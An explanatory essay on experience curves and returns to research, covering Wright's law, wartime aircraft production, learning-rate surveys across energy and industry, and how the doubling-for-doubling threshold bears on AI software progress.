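# Experience Curves and Returns to Research: How Often Efficiency Doubles When Output or Research Doubles, and What This Says About AI

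## What does it mean for efficiency to double when output or research doubles?

An experience curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to the total number of units made so far. In many industries, that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total doubles. For example, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, for more than four decades the price of solar panels fell by about 20% with each doubling of the capacity installed worldwide. The relation is also called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an engineer who described it for airplanes in 1936.

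In many technologies, performance also rises by a roughly constant percentage each time total research effort, rather than output, doubles. Energy planners use experience curves to judge how much support a young technology needs before it can compete, and economists use the research version to study how fast AI software could improve. The steepness of the relation matters a good deal for both purposes. A convenient reference point is doubling for doubling, where efficiency doubles each time output or research doubles. The same technology will generally have a different slope for output than for research.

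### The power law

Efficiency here is the inverse of unit cost. If the cost of making one watt of solar capacity falls from $2 to $1, efficiency doubles from half a watt per dollar to one. Costs have to be adjusted for inflation, and the unit has to stay the same over time, which is difficult. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared cost records for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They point out that a transistor inside a modern chip may perform quite differently from the earlier, separate component of the same name. They still use inflation-adjusted cost per unit because it suits so many different technologies.

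Their formula for the experience curve is

C = B × X^(−w)

where C is the cost of a unit and X is cumulative output, the total number of units ever made up to a given date (not the number made in one year). B is the cost at the point where X equals one, and w is the experience exponent.

When cumulative output X doubles, unit cost goes from B × X^(−w) to B × (2X)^(−w). Dividing the new cost by the old cancels B and X and leaves 2^(−w), so cost is multiplied by the same factor at every doubling, whether output goes from ten units to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. This factor is the progress ratio, the share of unit cost left after a doubling. The share removed, 1 − 2^(−w), is the learning rate. Efficiency is 1/C, so it grows by a factor of 2^w, which means w is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative output. If w = 1, cost halves each time output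 doubles, and if w = 0.5, output must double twice for efficiency to double once.

Papers use different symbols for the experience exponent, but the arithmetic is the same. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), which applies portfolio theory to investment in technologies that follow experience curves, uses α. Others use E or ω, sometimes with a minus sign in front.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into

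log C = log B − w × log X

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −w. The geometry behind this is simple enough. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a doubling of output always moves the point the same distance to the right, and a fall of (say) 20% in cost always moves it the same distance down. A run of doublings then traces a staircase of identical steps.

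In the International Energy Agency's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000), Clas-Otto Wene plots the prices of solar modules from 1976 to 1992 on both ordinary and logarithmic axes. His fitted curve starts at $32 per watt (in 1992 dollars) at one megawatt of cumulative sales and has an exponent of 0.29, which brings the price to $5.90 by 340 megawatts. On ordinary axes, the curve falls steeply and then flattens. Doubling cumulative sales from 3.125 megawatts cut a price of $22.80 by $4.10, while doubling them from 100 megawatts cut a price of $8.40 by only $1.50, but both cuts are 18%. Wene suspects that ordinary axes have led some writers to think that experience lowers costs only while a product is new.

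### Converting between the measures

Authors report different measures, which can be converted into one another. The exponent is w = −log₂(1 − learning rate), and output must double 1/w times for cost to halve.

| Learning rate | Progress ratio | Experience exponent (w) | Output doublings to halve cost (1/w) | Growth in cumulative output to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 | 6.6 | 96-fold |
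| 20% | 80% | 0.32 | 3.1 | 8.6-fold |
| 30% | 70% | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.8-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2-fold |

For the 20% row, suppose an industry has made 1,000 units and can make another for $100. At 2,000 units the cost is $80, at 4,000 it is $64, and at 8,000 it is $51.20. Three doublings don't quite halve the cost, because each 20% cut applies to a smaller amount than the last. The cost reaches $50 after about 3.1 doublings, at roughly 8,600 units. To reach $25, the industry must multiply its cumulative output by 8.6 again, to about 74,000 units.

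The last column shows that learning rates understate how far apart these industries are. A learning rate of 10% is half of 20%, but output must grow 96-fold to halve cost at the lower rate, compared with 8.6-fold at the higher one. Similarly, a 20% learning rate is two-fifths of the 50% rate at which cost halves with each doubling of output, but its slope is less than a third of the slope at that rate, which is one.

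Percentage changes in cost and efficiency are easy to confuse. A 20% fall in cost is a 25% rise in efficiency, and a 50% fall in cost is a 100% rise. In a footnote to his Our World in Data page, Max Roser calculates the learning rate for solar modules, which is the percentage fall in price per doubling of capacity. He uses prices of $106 per watt at 0.3 megawatts of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 per watt at about 579,000 megawatts in 2019. Capacity doubled 20.9 times and the price fell by a factor of about 281, so efficiency rose by 31% per doubling. Roser mistakenly uses 0.31 as the exponent in the formula and gets a learning rate of 19.3%. The correct exponent is log₂(1.31), or about 0.39, which gives a learning rate of about 24%. The mistake doesn't affect his headline figure of 20%, which he takes from an average over many studies. A calculation from two endpoints is crude in any case, because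 an unusual price in the first or last year can skew the result.

### Research in place of output

Returns to research, r, work the same way. Efficiency is proportional to R^r, where R is cumulative research effort. R can be measured as the total researcher-years that have gone into a technology, as its research spending divided by researchers' wages, or by a proxy such as the number of authors or tests run. When R doubles, efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. The essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the same scale for AI, with the number of researchers as the input and software efficiency as the output.

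In AI, efficiency is usually measured by the computation required rather than the money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency as the inverse of the training compute (the computation spent on building a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation, efficiency has doubled.

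Economists tend to begin with an equation for the improvement made in each year and not with the accumulated total. The one that Cunningham and colleagues use comes from the growth economist Charles Jones:

improvement per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labor in that year and A is the efficiency reached so far. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β for improvements becoming harder to find as efficiency rises. This equation is closely related to the experience curve. If λ is 1, meaning that no work is duplicated, adding up the improvements over time gives A^β = β × R, apart from a constant for the starting point. A is then proportional to R^(1/β), which is the same power law with r = 1/β.

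When β = 1, every researcher-year adds the same absolute amount to efficiency, so doubling accumulated research doubles efficiency (a slope of one). When β = 2, improvements get harder to find more quickly, r is 0.5, and doubling research raises efficiency by only 41%. If λ is below 1 and research labor grows at a steady rate, r becomes λ/β. r is easy to confuse with the exponent 1 − β in the equation, which Cunningham and colleagues also discuss at length, but that exponent is zero when r = 1 and λ = 1.

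### Speed per year and slope per doubling

People usually notice progress by the calendar: a product gets 10% cheaper every year, or a chip holds twice as many transistors every two years. A slope is a different thing, and the link between the two is a short piece of algebra that Nagy and colleagues credit to Devendra Sahal. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at a rate m per year and that cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g per year. Over any stretch of t years the logarithm of cost drops by mt while the logarithm of cumulative output rises by gt. Time cancels when one divides the first by the second, leaving

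w = m / g

The slope is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies and found that the exponents fitted directly to cost and output were close to this ratio. They also note that if annual output grows exponentially, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so the growth rate of annual output can often be used as the denominator.

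A ratio of this kind exists for any two steady trends, whether or not one causes the other. This also means that two industries can improve at the same yearly pace but have very different slopes. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated both rates for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* The table shows four products that illustrate this, with their yearly rates converted to percentages.

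| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative output | Experience exponent (w) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caprolactam (a raw material for nylon) | 10% | 15% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Polypropylene (a plastic) | 10% | 51% | 0.26 | 17% |
| Hard disk drives | 45% | 84% | 0.91 | 47% |
| Geothermal electricity | 5% | 5% | 0.91 | 47% |

Caprolactam and polypropylene both got cheaper by about 10% a year, fast enough to halve their cost in under seven years. But the cumulative output of polypropylene doubled about every twenty months, while that of caprolactam doubled only every five years. Polypropylene output therefore doubled nearly four times for each halving of cost, and caprolactam output less than one and a half times. The records cover only nine and eleven years, so the exact exponents are not very reliable, but the difference is too large to be due to rounding.

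The lower half of the table shows the reverse case. Hard disk drives and geothermal electricity have almost the same slope, but disks became cheaper much faster because their cumulative production grew much faster.

A product can also have a steep slope with very little progress if its cumulative output grows slowly enough. Milk has an exponent of 2.59 in the same data, far above the exponent of 1 at which efficiency doubles when output doubles, although the measure of its cost improved by only 2% a year. The exponent is high because cumulative output grew even more slowly, by 0.7% a year. That slow growth is partly a result of how the total is estimated. Nobody has a record of all the milk ever produced, so Lafond and colleagues estimate the total at the start of each series by dividing the first year's output by its growth rate. For a product whose output hardly grows, this makes the starting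 total very large and its later growth very slow, which they give as the reason milk's slope is so steep.

A technology's age affects how fast its price falls in the same way. At a fixed learning rate of 18%, the IEA observes, the solar industry could once cut its price by 18% by raising cumulative sales from one megawatt to two, but at 100 megawatts it had to sell another 100 for the same percentage cut. For conventional coal plants, a doubling might take around 1,000 gigawatts of new capacity, so experience would hardly change the price from one year to the next, whatever the learning rate.

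All of this also applies to research, where r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a ratio of this form for AI, with the efficiency of running models in the numerator, whereas earlier estimates used the efficiency of training them. The two can improve at different rates, so anyone reporting an r for AI has to say which efficiency it refers to. In the denominator, growth in the number of researchers can replace growth in cumulative research only while the workforce expands at a steady rate. A team that stays at 100 people has put in 1,000 researcher-years after ten years and 2,000 after twenty, so its cumulative effort has doubled while its headcount has not grown. The next doubling takes another twenty years. Even with r = 1, the team's efficiency would rise by the same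 absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

In ordinary industry, a slope of one has no special significance. An exponent of 0.9 means a learning rate of 46% and an exponent of 1.1 means one of 53%, so a manufacturer who moved from the first to the second would have somewhat lower costs. How fast costs fall over time still depends on how quickly customers order more units or managers hire more researchers, which they mostly do for reasons of their own. A slope of one becomes a dividing line only where the product itself does the research, because each gain in efficiency then enlarges the research effort behind the next. In that case, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, progress fades if r is below one and accelerates if r is above it.

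## What did the first studies of factories find?

In 1922 Theodore Wright began to study how the cost of an airplane changes as a factory builds more of them. He published his results in 1936, when he was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. He plotted the labor, materials and overhead for an airplane against its place in the production sequence, and on logarithmic axes the points lay close to straight lines. The labor needed per airplane fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number built, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. According to Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, engineers came to accept this as the standard figure and spoke of the "20 percent learning curve".

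Wright had data on few airplanes. One of his series covered fewer than 150 and another fewer than 40, as Kazuhiro Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*, a history of one wartime bomber factory. Wright measured the average labor per airplane over all those built so far, while many later studies measure the labor in the latest one. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, credits the latter measure to J. R. Crawford, who worked with data from the Second World War.

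If the first N airplanes take an average of a × N^(−w) hours of labor each, their total labor is a × N^(1−w), and the Nth airplane takes roughly (1 − w) × a × N^(−w). On log-log axes, the curves for the average and the latest airplane have the same slope once N is large, but with w = 0.32 the latest airplane takes 68% as much labor as the average. If the first 100 airplanes took 1,000 hours each on average, the hundredth took about 680. A cost estimator who confuses the two curves will be far off even with the right learning rate.

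Wright attributed the savings to workers becoming more proficient, fewer changes "to disconcert the workman", set-up time spread over more airplanes, and better tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Mishina observes that Adam Smith gave almost the same reasons in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory. But Smith was explaining the effect of scale, meaning how many pins the factory makes in a day, not how many it has ever made. The effects of scale and cumulative output are hard to separate because monthly output and cumulative output usually rise together. Mishina suspects that Wright had no preference between the two measures, and numbered the airplanes because they took so long to build, and customers ordered so few, that a monthly rate would have been awkward to measure.

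### Wartime airframes

Production runs were much longer during the Second World War. In September 1941, Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle delivered the first five B-17 bombers of the version meant for mass production, and each airframe (the airplane without its engines and armament) took about 142,800 hours of direct labor. By August 1944, an airframe took about 15,300 hours. Mishina fitted an ordinary learning curve to 40 months of these records and found that labor fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, which gives w = 0.47.

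The economist Armen Alchian analyzed records from 22 airframe factories, including this one, for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In 1948 he was looking for cost estimates for alternative weapon systems. The records showed that relating cost to the rate of output while ignoring the number of units made was an error, one he calls potentially embarrassing. Alchian (1963) says he had finished the paper, *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, by 1949 but couldn't publish it because it relied on classified data.

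Alchian also tested how well the curves could forecast. Learning rates differed between types of airplane, so an average curve could not predict them all accurately. He tried an industry-wide curve and separate curves for bombers, fighters and trainers. Colasuonno reports that the weighted average error over the first 1,000 airplanes was 25% either way. A curve fitted to the manufacturer's own record reduced the error only to about 22%. These errors were larger than the effect of doubling output, which reduces labor per unit by 20% on the standard curve. Alchian found that labor per unit was still falling at the end of his data, but he couldn't say whether it would keep falling at much larger outputs.

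Forecasters still have this problem. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) cites work by Fox and colleagues, who found that forecasts of labor hours can be unreliable even when a single factory makes a nearly identical product in large lots, with no breaks or design changes. A close fit to past data doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast either.

Alchian's 25% error looks tolerable compared with the error from assuming that costs stay level. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, complains that managers outside the aircraft industry usually made that assumption, and argues that learning curves do better. If hours per unit fall by 20% with each doubling of output, a manager who ignores three doublings will overestimate the hours per unit by 95%.

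One reason for the errors is that a factory's curve is a sum of smaller curves. In 1952 Werner Hirsch measured a manufacturer's departments separately and found average progress ratios of 75.4% for assembly and 87.1% for machining, or learning rates of about 25% and 13%. Hirschmann's similar rule of thumb is that the progress ratio is about 80% where three-quarters of the labor is assembly, as in airframes, and about 90% where three-quarters is machine work, because machines set the pace and leave people less to improve.

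In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, Asher (1956) therefore questioned whether the straight line on logarithmic axes is accurate. A total can only follow a straight line if all its components have the same slope. Suppose that the first unit takes 75 hours of assembly and 25 of machining, and that each improves at Hirsch's rate. The total at first falls by about 22% per doubling. After ten doublings, assembly takes 4.5 hours and machining 6.3. Machining, which improves more slowly, is now most of the work, so the next doubling saves only about 18%. The bend is slight enough to miss in a short series, but extending the straight line would underestimate the hours that later units take.

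### From labor hours to the cost of an industry

These studies mostly counted hours of labor in one plant. Around 1970, the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, claimed that the relation also held for the total cost of a product across a whole industry. Dutton, Thomas and Butler trace the idea from aircraft factories to its popularity among management consultants in *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology*. They found that applied researchers had often ignored the conditions that the leading theoretical studies attached to it.

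The experience curve probably appealed to strategists because it lets a company plan its prices years ahead. In the usual economic theory of the firm, cost depends on decisions such as how fast to run the factory. With an experience curve, the cost of the first unit and the learning rate are enough to predict the cost of every later unit. But applying the curve to all costs across an industry also assumes that other costs fall as labor does and that one firm's experience helps its competitors.

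The price of the B-17 fell much more slowly than the labor needed to build it. The government paid Boeing $242,200 for the first B-17E, the earliest mass-produced version, and $144,824 for its last B-17, a fall of 40% over nearly 13 doublings of output. The price therefore fell about 4% per doubling, while labor fell 28%. Wartime inflation and the addition of more guns hide part of the saving. But materials made up most of the cost of an airplane, and their cost need not fall in step with labor hours.

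Factories can also trade labor for other costs. Colasuonno describes a case from G. W. Carr's work in which two competing manufacturers had almost identical overall costs. One used a lot of expensive labor and few tools, while the other spent heavily on tooling and used about 20% less labor. The second would look much more efficient if compared by labor hours alone, which is why Carr wanted comparisons in dollars per airplane.

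Hirschmann's article, which predates the consultants' version, offers better support for an industry-wide cost curve. He looked at fluid catalytic crackers, the refinery units that break heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. By 1955, after the industry had installed about 3 million barrels of daily capacity, duplicating the capacity of the original 1942 plant took only a third of the steel and a third of the investment. This gives a learning rate of about 20% in constant dollars, but only 6% before adjusting for inflation, because construction prices more than doubled over the period.

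Hirschmann had only two cost points here, which aren't enough to show whether the line was straight. He concludes that most of the gain came from engineers and researchers working out what to build, because builders could hardly have saved two-thirds of the steel by getting better at putting up the same plant. An industry's cumulative output is a proxy for both this design work and practice on the shop floor, and the slope doesn't separate the two.

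Some experience clearly passed between firms. Boeing helped Douglas and Vega build the B-17 under license. But this was deliberate help with a single design in wartime, and ordinary competitors have less reason to help each other.

### Was it experience?

Even within one factory, other things change while output accumulates. Liberty ships, the standardized cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the war, were for decades a textbook case of learning. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records on the yards' investment and the ships' quality. Estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to the new investment data. When a yard installs cranes and other equipment as its output grows, a calculation that omits the equipment overstates the effect of experience. Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the measured productivity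 gain at the expense of quality. If a ship takes fewer hours because the yard built it less well, its lower cost overstates the rise in efficiency.

Neither explanation works for the B-17. Boeing had made 96% of its wartime investment in Plant No. 2 by the end of 1942, and invested nothing in productive capacity while building the last two versions. It had equipped the plant to build 75 airplanes a month, yet the plant delivered 362 in March 1944. The airplanes weren't getting simpler either. Boeing made more than 1,500 engineering changes to the mass-produced versions, few of them to make manufacturing easier. Army inspectors checked the airplanes rigorously before accepting them, and Mishina found no reports of quality problems.

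More surprisingly, he couldn't trace the gain to the skill of individual workers. The hours kept falling even as Boeing's experienced craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors and the company had to lower its hiring standards to replace them. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, and when efficiency peaked, most of the people on the floor had held a factory job for only a year or two.

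The average time an airplane spent in the building fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. The number of unfinished airplanes in a plant equals the time each one spends there multiplied by the rate of output, so a plant with floor space for 150 airplanes can deliver 100 a month if each takes a month and a half, or 300 if each takes half a month. The superintendent of tooling gave much of the credit for the faster pace to better tools, mainly because parts became more interchangeable and assemblers had less to redo. Assembly took about 80% of the direct labor, so reducing this rework mattered more than faster machining.

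So what Boeing learned was held largely in its tools and in how it organized production, where it could remain after the people who helped create it left. Mishina doesn't deny that workers learned, and Boeing used more than 2,000 of their suggestions in 1944 alone. But he argues that the workforce itself could not have stored the knowledge, because so many people were leaving.

### Forgetting

In real factories, unit labor sometimes keeps rising, which a pure learning curve can't explain because cumulative output never falls. Labor per B-17 rose from its low of 15,300 hours to about 21,400 by December 1944, as Boeing cut production. Hirschmann describes similar setbacks as common enough in aircraft plants to have a name, the "scallop". They followed a halt, a move to a new building or a change of model, and labor usually fell back toward its earlier trend soon afterward.

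The economist Lanier Benkard studied the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built 250 of between 1970 and 1984. The first 112 followed an ordinary experience curve with a learning rate of 30%, and by then an airplane needed about a sixth of the labor of the first. The hours per airplane then rose and peaked again at number 181. A strike is unlikely to explain that peak, because it happened more than two years earlier. Lockheed's output had meanwhile varied between 4 and 42 airplanes a year.

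Benkard accounts for this by letting experience wear off. In his model, which follows earlier work on wartime shipyards by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, the stock of experience in a given month is

E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + airplanes built last month

where δ is the share that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, E is simply cumulative output. Benkard estimates δ at 0.96, which means that only 61% of the experience a firm has in January is left a year later. With this one extra parameter, the sum of squared errors drops from 12.9 to 2.9.

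When experience fades by 4% a month, recent output counts for more than old output. At a constant q airplanes a month, the stock of experience stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly addition, at E = q/0.04, or 25 months' worth of output. At 42 airplanes a year the stock would level off near 88 airplanes, and at 4 a year near 8. Cumulative output would keep doubling, but labor per airplane would settle at a floor, which would be lower at higher rates of production.

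Forgetting also affects how to read the slope, because an ordinary learning curve measures the net effect of learning and forgetting. Benkard's learning rates rise to between 35% and 40% when he measures them against surviving experience (E), but these are savings per doubling of E, and a factory may not be able to double E. They correspond to exponents of 0.62 to 0.74, still below one. Benkard adds that when production runs smoothly, the same data could fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with 5% forgetting.

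Experience didn't transfer fully between products either. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, built in the same plants as the other versions, and Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the tasks overlapped. He takes this as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over to a different airplane. This suggests that an industry's combined output overstates the experience any one of its factories has.

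Benkard thinks that airplane makers forget because their experience resides in their workers. Lockheed's union contract let senior employees move into better jobs that opened up and displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so a single vacancy might reshuffle as many as ten positions. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the B-17, where constant turnover did not cause similar forgetting. The rate of production may explain some of the difference, since a worker who repeats a task a few times a month is more likely to forget it than one who repeats it several times a day.

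Other evidence suggests that forgetting is less general than the L-1011 case implies. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) used better data on the shipyards and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had, possibly zero. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes research on the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, in the months around strikes. Costs rose slightly but soon returned to normal, which the economists attributed to supervisors and managers who stayed on the production line and preserved the knowledge.

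The strikes are weaker evidence against Benkard's model than they seem. At his rate of loss, a three-month stoppage would erase about 12% of accumulated experience and raise labor per airplane by only 8% or 9%, so a slight rise roughly fits the model. A slump that lasts for years, and in which managers leave too, would be a harder test.

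## How many products have halved in cost with each doubling of output?

Very few products have, and most of the apparent cases are doubtful. Lafond and colleagues estimated the experience exponent w for 51 products and found seven with a value of 1 or more, which means that cost at least halved with each doubling of cumulative output. They are automobiles, milk, isopropyl alcohol (a solvent), neoprene rubber, phthalic anhydride (an ingredient of plastics), titanium dioxide (a white pigment) and sodium. Another 23 products had exponents between 0.5 and 1, and the other 21 were below 0.5. The median was about 0.6, a learning rate of 34%.

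The products best known for getting cheaper aren't among the seven. Hard disk drives come close at 0.91, followed by transistors at 0.85 and DRAM, the main memory chips of computers, at 0.68. At that slope, DRAM makers had to double cumulative output about one and a half times to halve the cost. Chips got cheaper so quickly partly because output doubled so often. Cumulative output grew by 79% a year for transistors and 89% for DRAM. Photovoltaics are well below the median at 0.38, and wind turbines are last at 0.07.

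### Why the seven are doubtful

The table shows what lies behind the seven high exponents. Its last two columns are calculations from the published estimates.

| Product | Years of data | Yearly improvement | Yearly growth of cumulative output | w | Rough standard error of w | Earlier output assumed, in years of output at the first year's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | 21 | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.83 | 0.4 | 38 |
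| Milk | 78 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.59 | 0.4 | 125 |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 9 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 1.68 | 0.4 | 45 |
| Neoprene rubber | 13 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.45 | 0.4 | 66 |
| Phthalic anhydride | 18 | 7.3% | 6.0% | 1.20 | 0.6 | 16 |
| Titanium dioxide | 9 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.19 | 0.6 | 32 |
| Sodium | 16 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.18 | 0.5 | 76 |

The products in this table mostly grew slowly, and none improved especially fast. They include the six products, out of all 51, whose cumulative output grew most slowly, and only phthalic anhydride grew at a more ordinary pace. When cumulative output grows this slowly, even a small yearly improvement gives a steep slope. The typical product's cumulative output grew by around 13% a year, so its cost would have had to fall by about 12% a year to reach a slope of one. Slow growth doesn't guarantee a high exponent, though. The cumulative output of carbon black, a pigment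 and filler for tires, grew by less than 5% a year, and its exponent is only 0.28.

Part of the slow growth comes from Lafond and colleagues' correction for earlier output, which assumes that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data. The correction adds five years' worth of output if that rate is 20%, but 66 years' worth if it is 1.5%, in which case the few years of actual data hardly increase the total.

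Neoprene shows how far off this can be. DuPont, which developed neoprene, began selling it in the early 1930s. Many of the chemicals in the data come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group report, and if neoprene's 13 years are among them, the record starts no later than 1960. Manufacturers had then been producing it for at most about 30 years, not 66. Starting from 30 years' worth of output lowers w from 1.45 to about 0.7. The real total was probably smaller, because a new product sells little at first, and that would lower w further.

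Milk is different because people had kept cows for thousands of years before anyone recorded the yield. Over the 78 years of data, the measure of efficiency rose about 4.7-fold, or 2.2 doublings. With the correction, cumulative output grew by only about 80%, less than one doubling, which gives the exponent of 2.59. If counting instead starts in the first recorded year, as if there had been no milk before it, cumulative output doubles nearly seven times. The value of w between the two endpoints then drops to about 0.33, equivalent to the 20% learning rate of the early airplane factories. The exponent therefore depends heavily on a guess about earlier output. The larger guess is more realistic, so the high figure isn't exactly an error. But it mostly reflects how little cumulative output changed, and it is weak evidence that producing more milk made dairies more efficient.

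The two highest exponents, those for automobiles and milk, don't refer to cost either. Lafond and colleagues used a measure of performance for both, and for automobiles they measured experience by distance driven instead of the number of cars built. Strictly speaking, then, five of the 49 products halved in cost, and all five are industrial chemicals.

Those five estimates are also imprecise. Lafond and colleagues fit w to year-to-year changes in cost and cumulative output, and their formula gives a standard error, assuming each year's deviation is independent of the others. None of the five chemicals is more than two standard errors above one. Some products just below one are similarly uncertain. Hard disks, at 0.91 with a standard error of 0.14, could easily have a true exponent of one. Transistors, at 0.85 with a standard error of 0.06, probably don't, and photovoltaics are about nine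 standard errors below one.

Finally, the sample favors products that improved. Lafond and colleagues began with 53 technologies that had already shown a statistically significant rate of improvement, which excluded products with no clear trend. They then dropped electric ranges, whose output had not grown, and DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data. The database was compiled from previously published experience curves, and researchers have more reason to publish a curve for a product that got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn that it isn't a representative sample. The share for products in general is therefore probably lower than seven in 51, even if the doubtful cases are counted.

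### Energy technologies

Energy researchers have collected more learning rates than anyone else, because their models of future power systems depend on them. *Learning Rates for Energy Technologies* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2001) estimates rates from 26 data sets, which cover energy technologies from gas pipelines to compact fluorescent lamps and a few products from other sectors, such as the Model T Ford. The median is 16% to 17%, or a w of about 0.26. No data set reaches 50%, the rate at which each doubling of output halves cost and w equals one. The highest rate, 37%, is for the share of electricity lost in direct-current converters, not for their cost.

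The highest learning rate for cost is 34% (w = 0.60), for power plants that combine gas and steam turbines. The lowest rate in the collection, −11%, is for the same kind of plant, and means that its price rose by 11% with each doubling of output. The 34% comes from costs in rich countries between 1984 and 1994, and the −11% from worldwide prices between 1981 and 1991. McDonald and Schrattenholzer think that a small number of sellers may have kept prices up during those years.

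They compared their results with a compilation by Dutton and Thomas of more than 100 studies of individual manufacturing firms. The median rate in those studies was slightly higher, at 19% to 20%, but again all the rates were below 50%. The similarity matters because most of the energy figures are based on a whole industry's output, while the manufacturing figures are based on a single firm's.

Prices can fall by more than half per doubling for a while even when costs do not. In data from the International Energy Agency, the price of Brazilian ethanol fell by 10% per doubling of output at first, then by 53%, and then by 21%. The corresponding figures for solar modules in Europe were 16%, 47% and 21%. Building on earlier work by the Boston Consulting Group, the agency suggests that sellers at first let prices fall more slowly than costs, so their margins grow. Competition eventually forces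 a "shakeout" in which prices fall faster than costs, and after that the two fall together.

If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of output and prices fall by only 10%, the ratio of price to cost rises by an eighth per doubling and is 60% higher after four doublings. To restore the original ratio within the next doubling, prices must fall by half. Price data from that doubling alone would therefore show a halving, even though costs fell by only the usual 20%.

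A much larger and more recent collection leads to the same conclusion. *A review of methods to analyze technological change in industry* (Toribio-Ramirez, van der Zwaan and colleagues, 2025) gathered 519 published learning rates for energy technologies and found a mean of 15%. Among the estimates where the curve fitted the data well, the mean and median were both 18%. Only solar photovoltaics and biomass have any estimates above 50%, with maxima of 73% and 58%, but their averages are 21% and 15%. A log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve) fits the 519 rates best, and with the reported mean and spread, less than 2% of that distribution lies above 50%.

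That is a share of estimates rather than technologies, and 153 of the 519 estimates are for photovoltaics. Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues suggest that these estimates vary so much partly because some studies use market prices instead of costs and because studies differ in what they count as learning. The highest group is solar estimates centered on the years since 2010, which average 45%, or a w of 0.86, still below one.

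### Other industries, and prices that rise

The same review includes 226 learning rates for industrial processes, most of them for an entire sector of one country's economy. The mean is 11%, lower than for energy, but the standard deviation is 19 percentage points. If the rates were normally distributed, about 2% would be above 50% and more than a quarter would be below zero. With this much spread, a few rates would exceed 50% even if no industry had a true rate that high. Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues could not explain all of the variation. Some of the high rates for ceramics, glass and bricks, for example, are based on labor cost, so changes in a country's economy may have affected them.

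*The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"* (Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew, 2017) studies individual products in India, using company records from 1988 to 2012 that cover more than 2,000 manufactured goods. It measures experience by how many units of a product a firm had itself made, and leaves out products already present in the first year because the firm's earlier output of them is unknown. It uses inflation-adjusted price to measure cost. This is a fairly small weakness, because among single-product firms, where both figures are available, a 10% difference in unit cost went with a 9.5% to 9.9% difference in price.

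Of the 25 selected products they list, 13 fall in price as the firm makes more and 12 rise. The steepest fall is for pollution control equipment, with an exponent of 0.50 and a learning rate of 29%. The learning rate is 23% for washing machines and 11% for passenger cars. The steepest rise is for equipment that moves materials around a factory or warehouse, whose price goes up by 52% with each doubling of output.

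Dosi and colleagues suspect that these firms were making better products, not becoming less efficient. One firm's price for the category "CD/DVD" jumped in 2000, probably because the firm had switched from CDs to DVDs. A firm that repeatedly replaces its product with a better and more expensive one can become more efficient at making each version while its average price rises. Spending patterns fit this explanation. Firms that spent more on research tended to have flatter or rising price curves, while those that spent more on equipment mostly had steeper falls. If the explanation is right, price per unit understates the efficiency gains, and some of the true slopes are steeper than the measured ones.

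However, the study gives no reliable share of products whose price at least halves with each doubling of output. A footnote puts the average coefficient over all products at −1.60, which would mean that the typical price falls by two-thirds with each doubling. That is hard to reconcile with the study's list of 25 products, where the steepest coefficient is −0.50, or with its emphasis on rising prices. The list can't settle the matter because it isn't a random sample.

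### Where cost did not fall

In some industries, cost barely falls as output grows. Brian Potter's *Where are my damn learning curves?* examines American housebuilding. The country had about 45 million homes in 1950 and has since built more than 100 million, which is about 1.7 doublings of cumulative output. Even a 10% learning rate should have made a home about a sixth cheaper to build, but Potter finds no such fall.

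Learning curves do appear within individual building projects. A 1965 United Nations report collected studies of repetitive building work from a dozen countries, and in most cases crews became faster as they went along. In a series of identical apartment blocks, later floors took less time than earlier ones, and so did later blocks, but crews lost some of the gain whenever they started a new block. Productivity also fell after interruptions, at one site after a year's closure and at another after a week's break for Easter.

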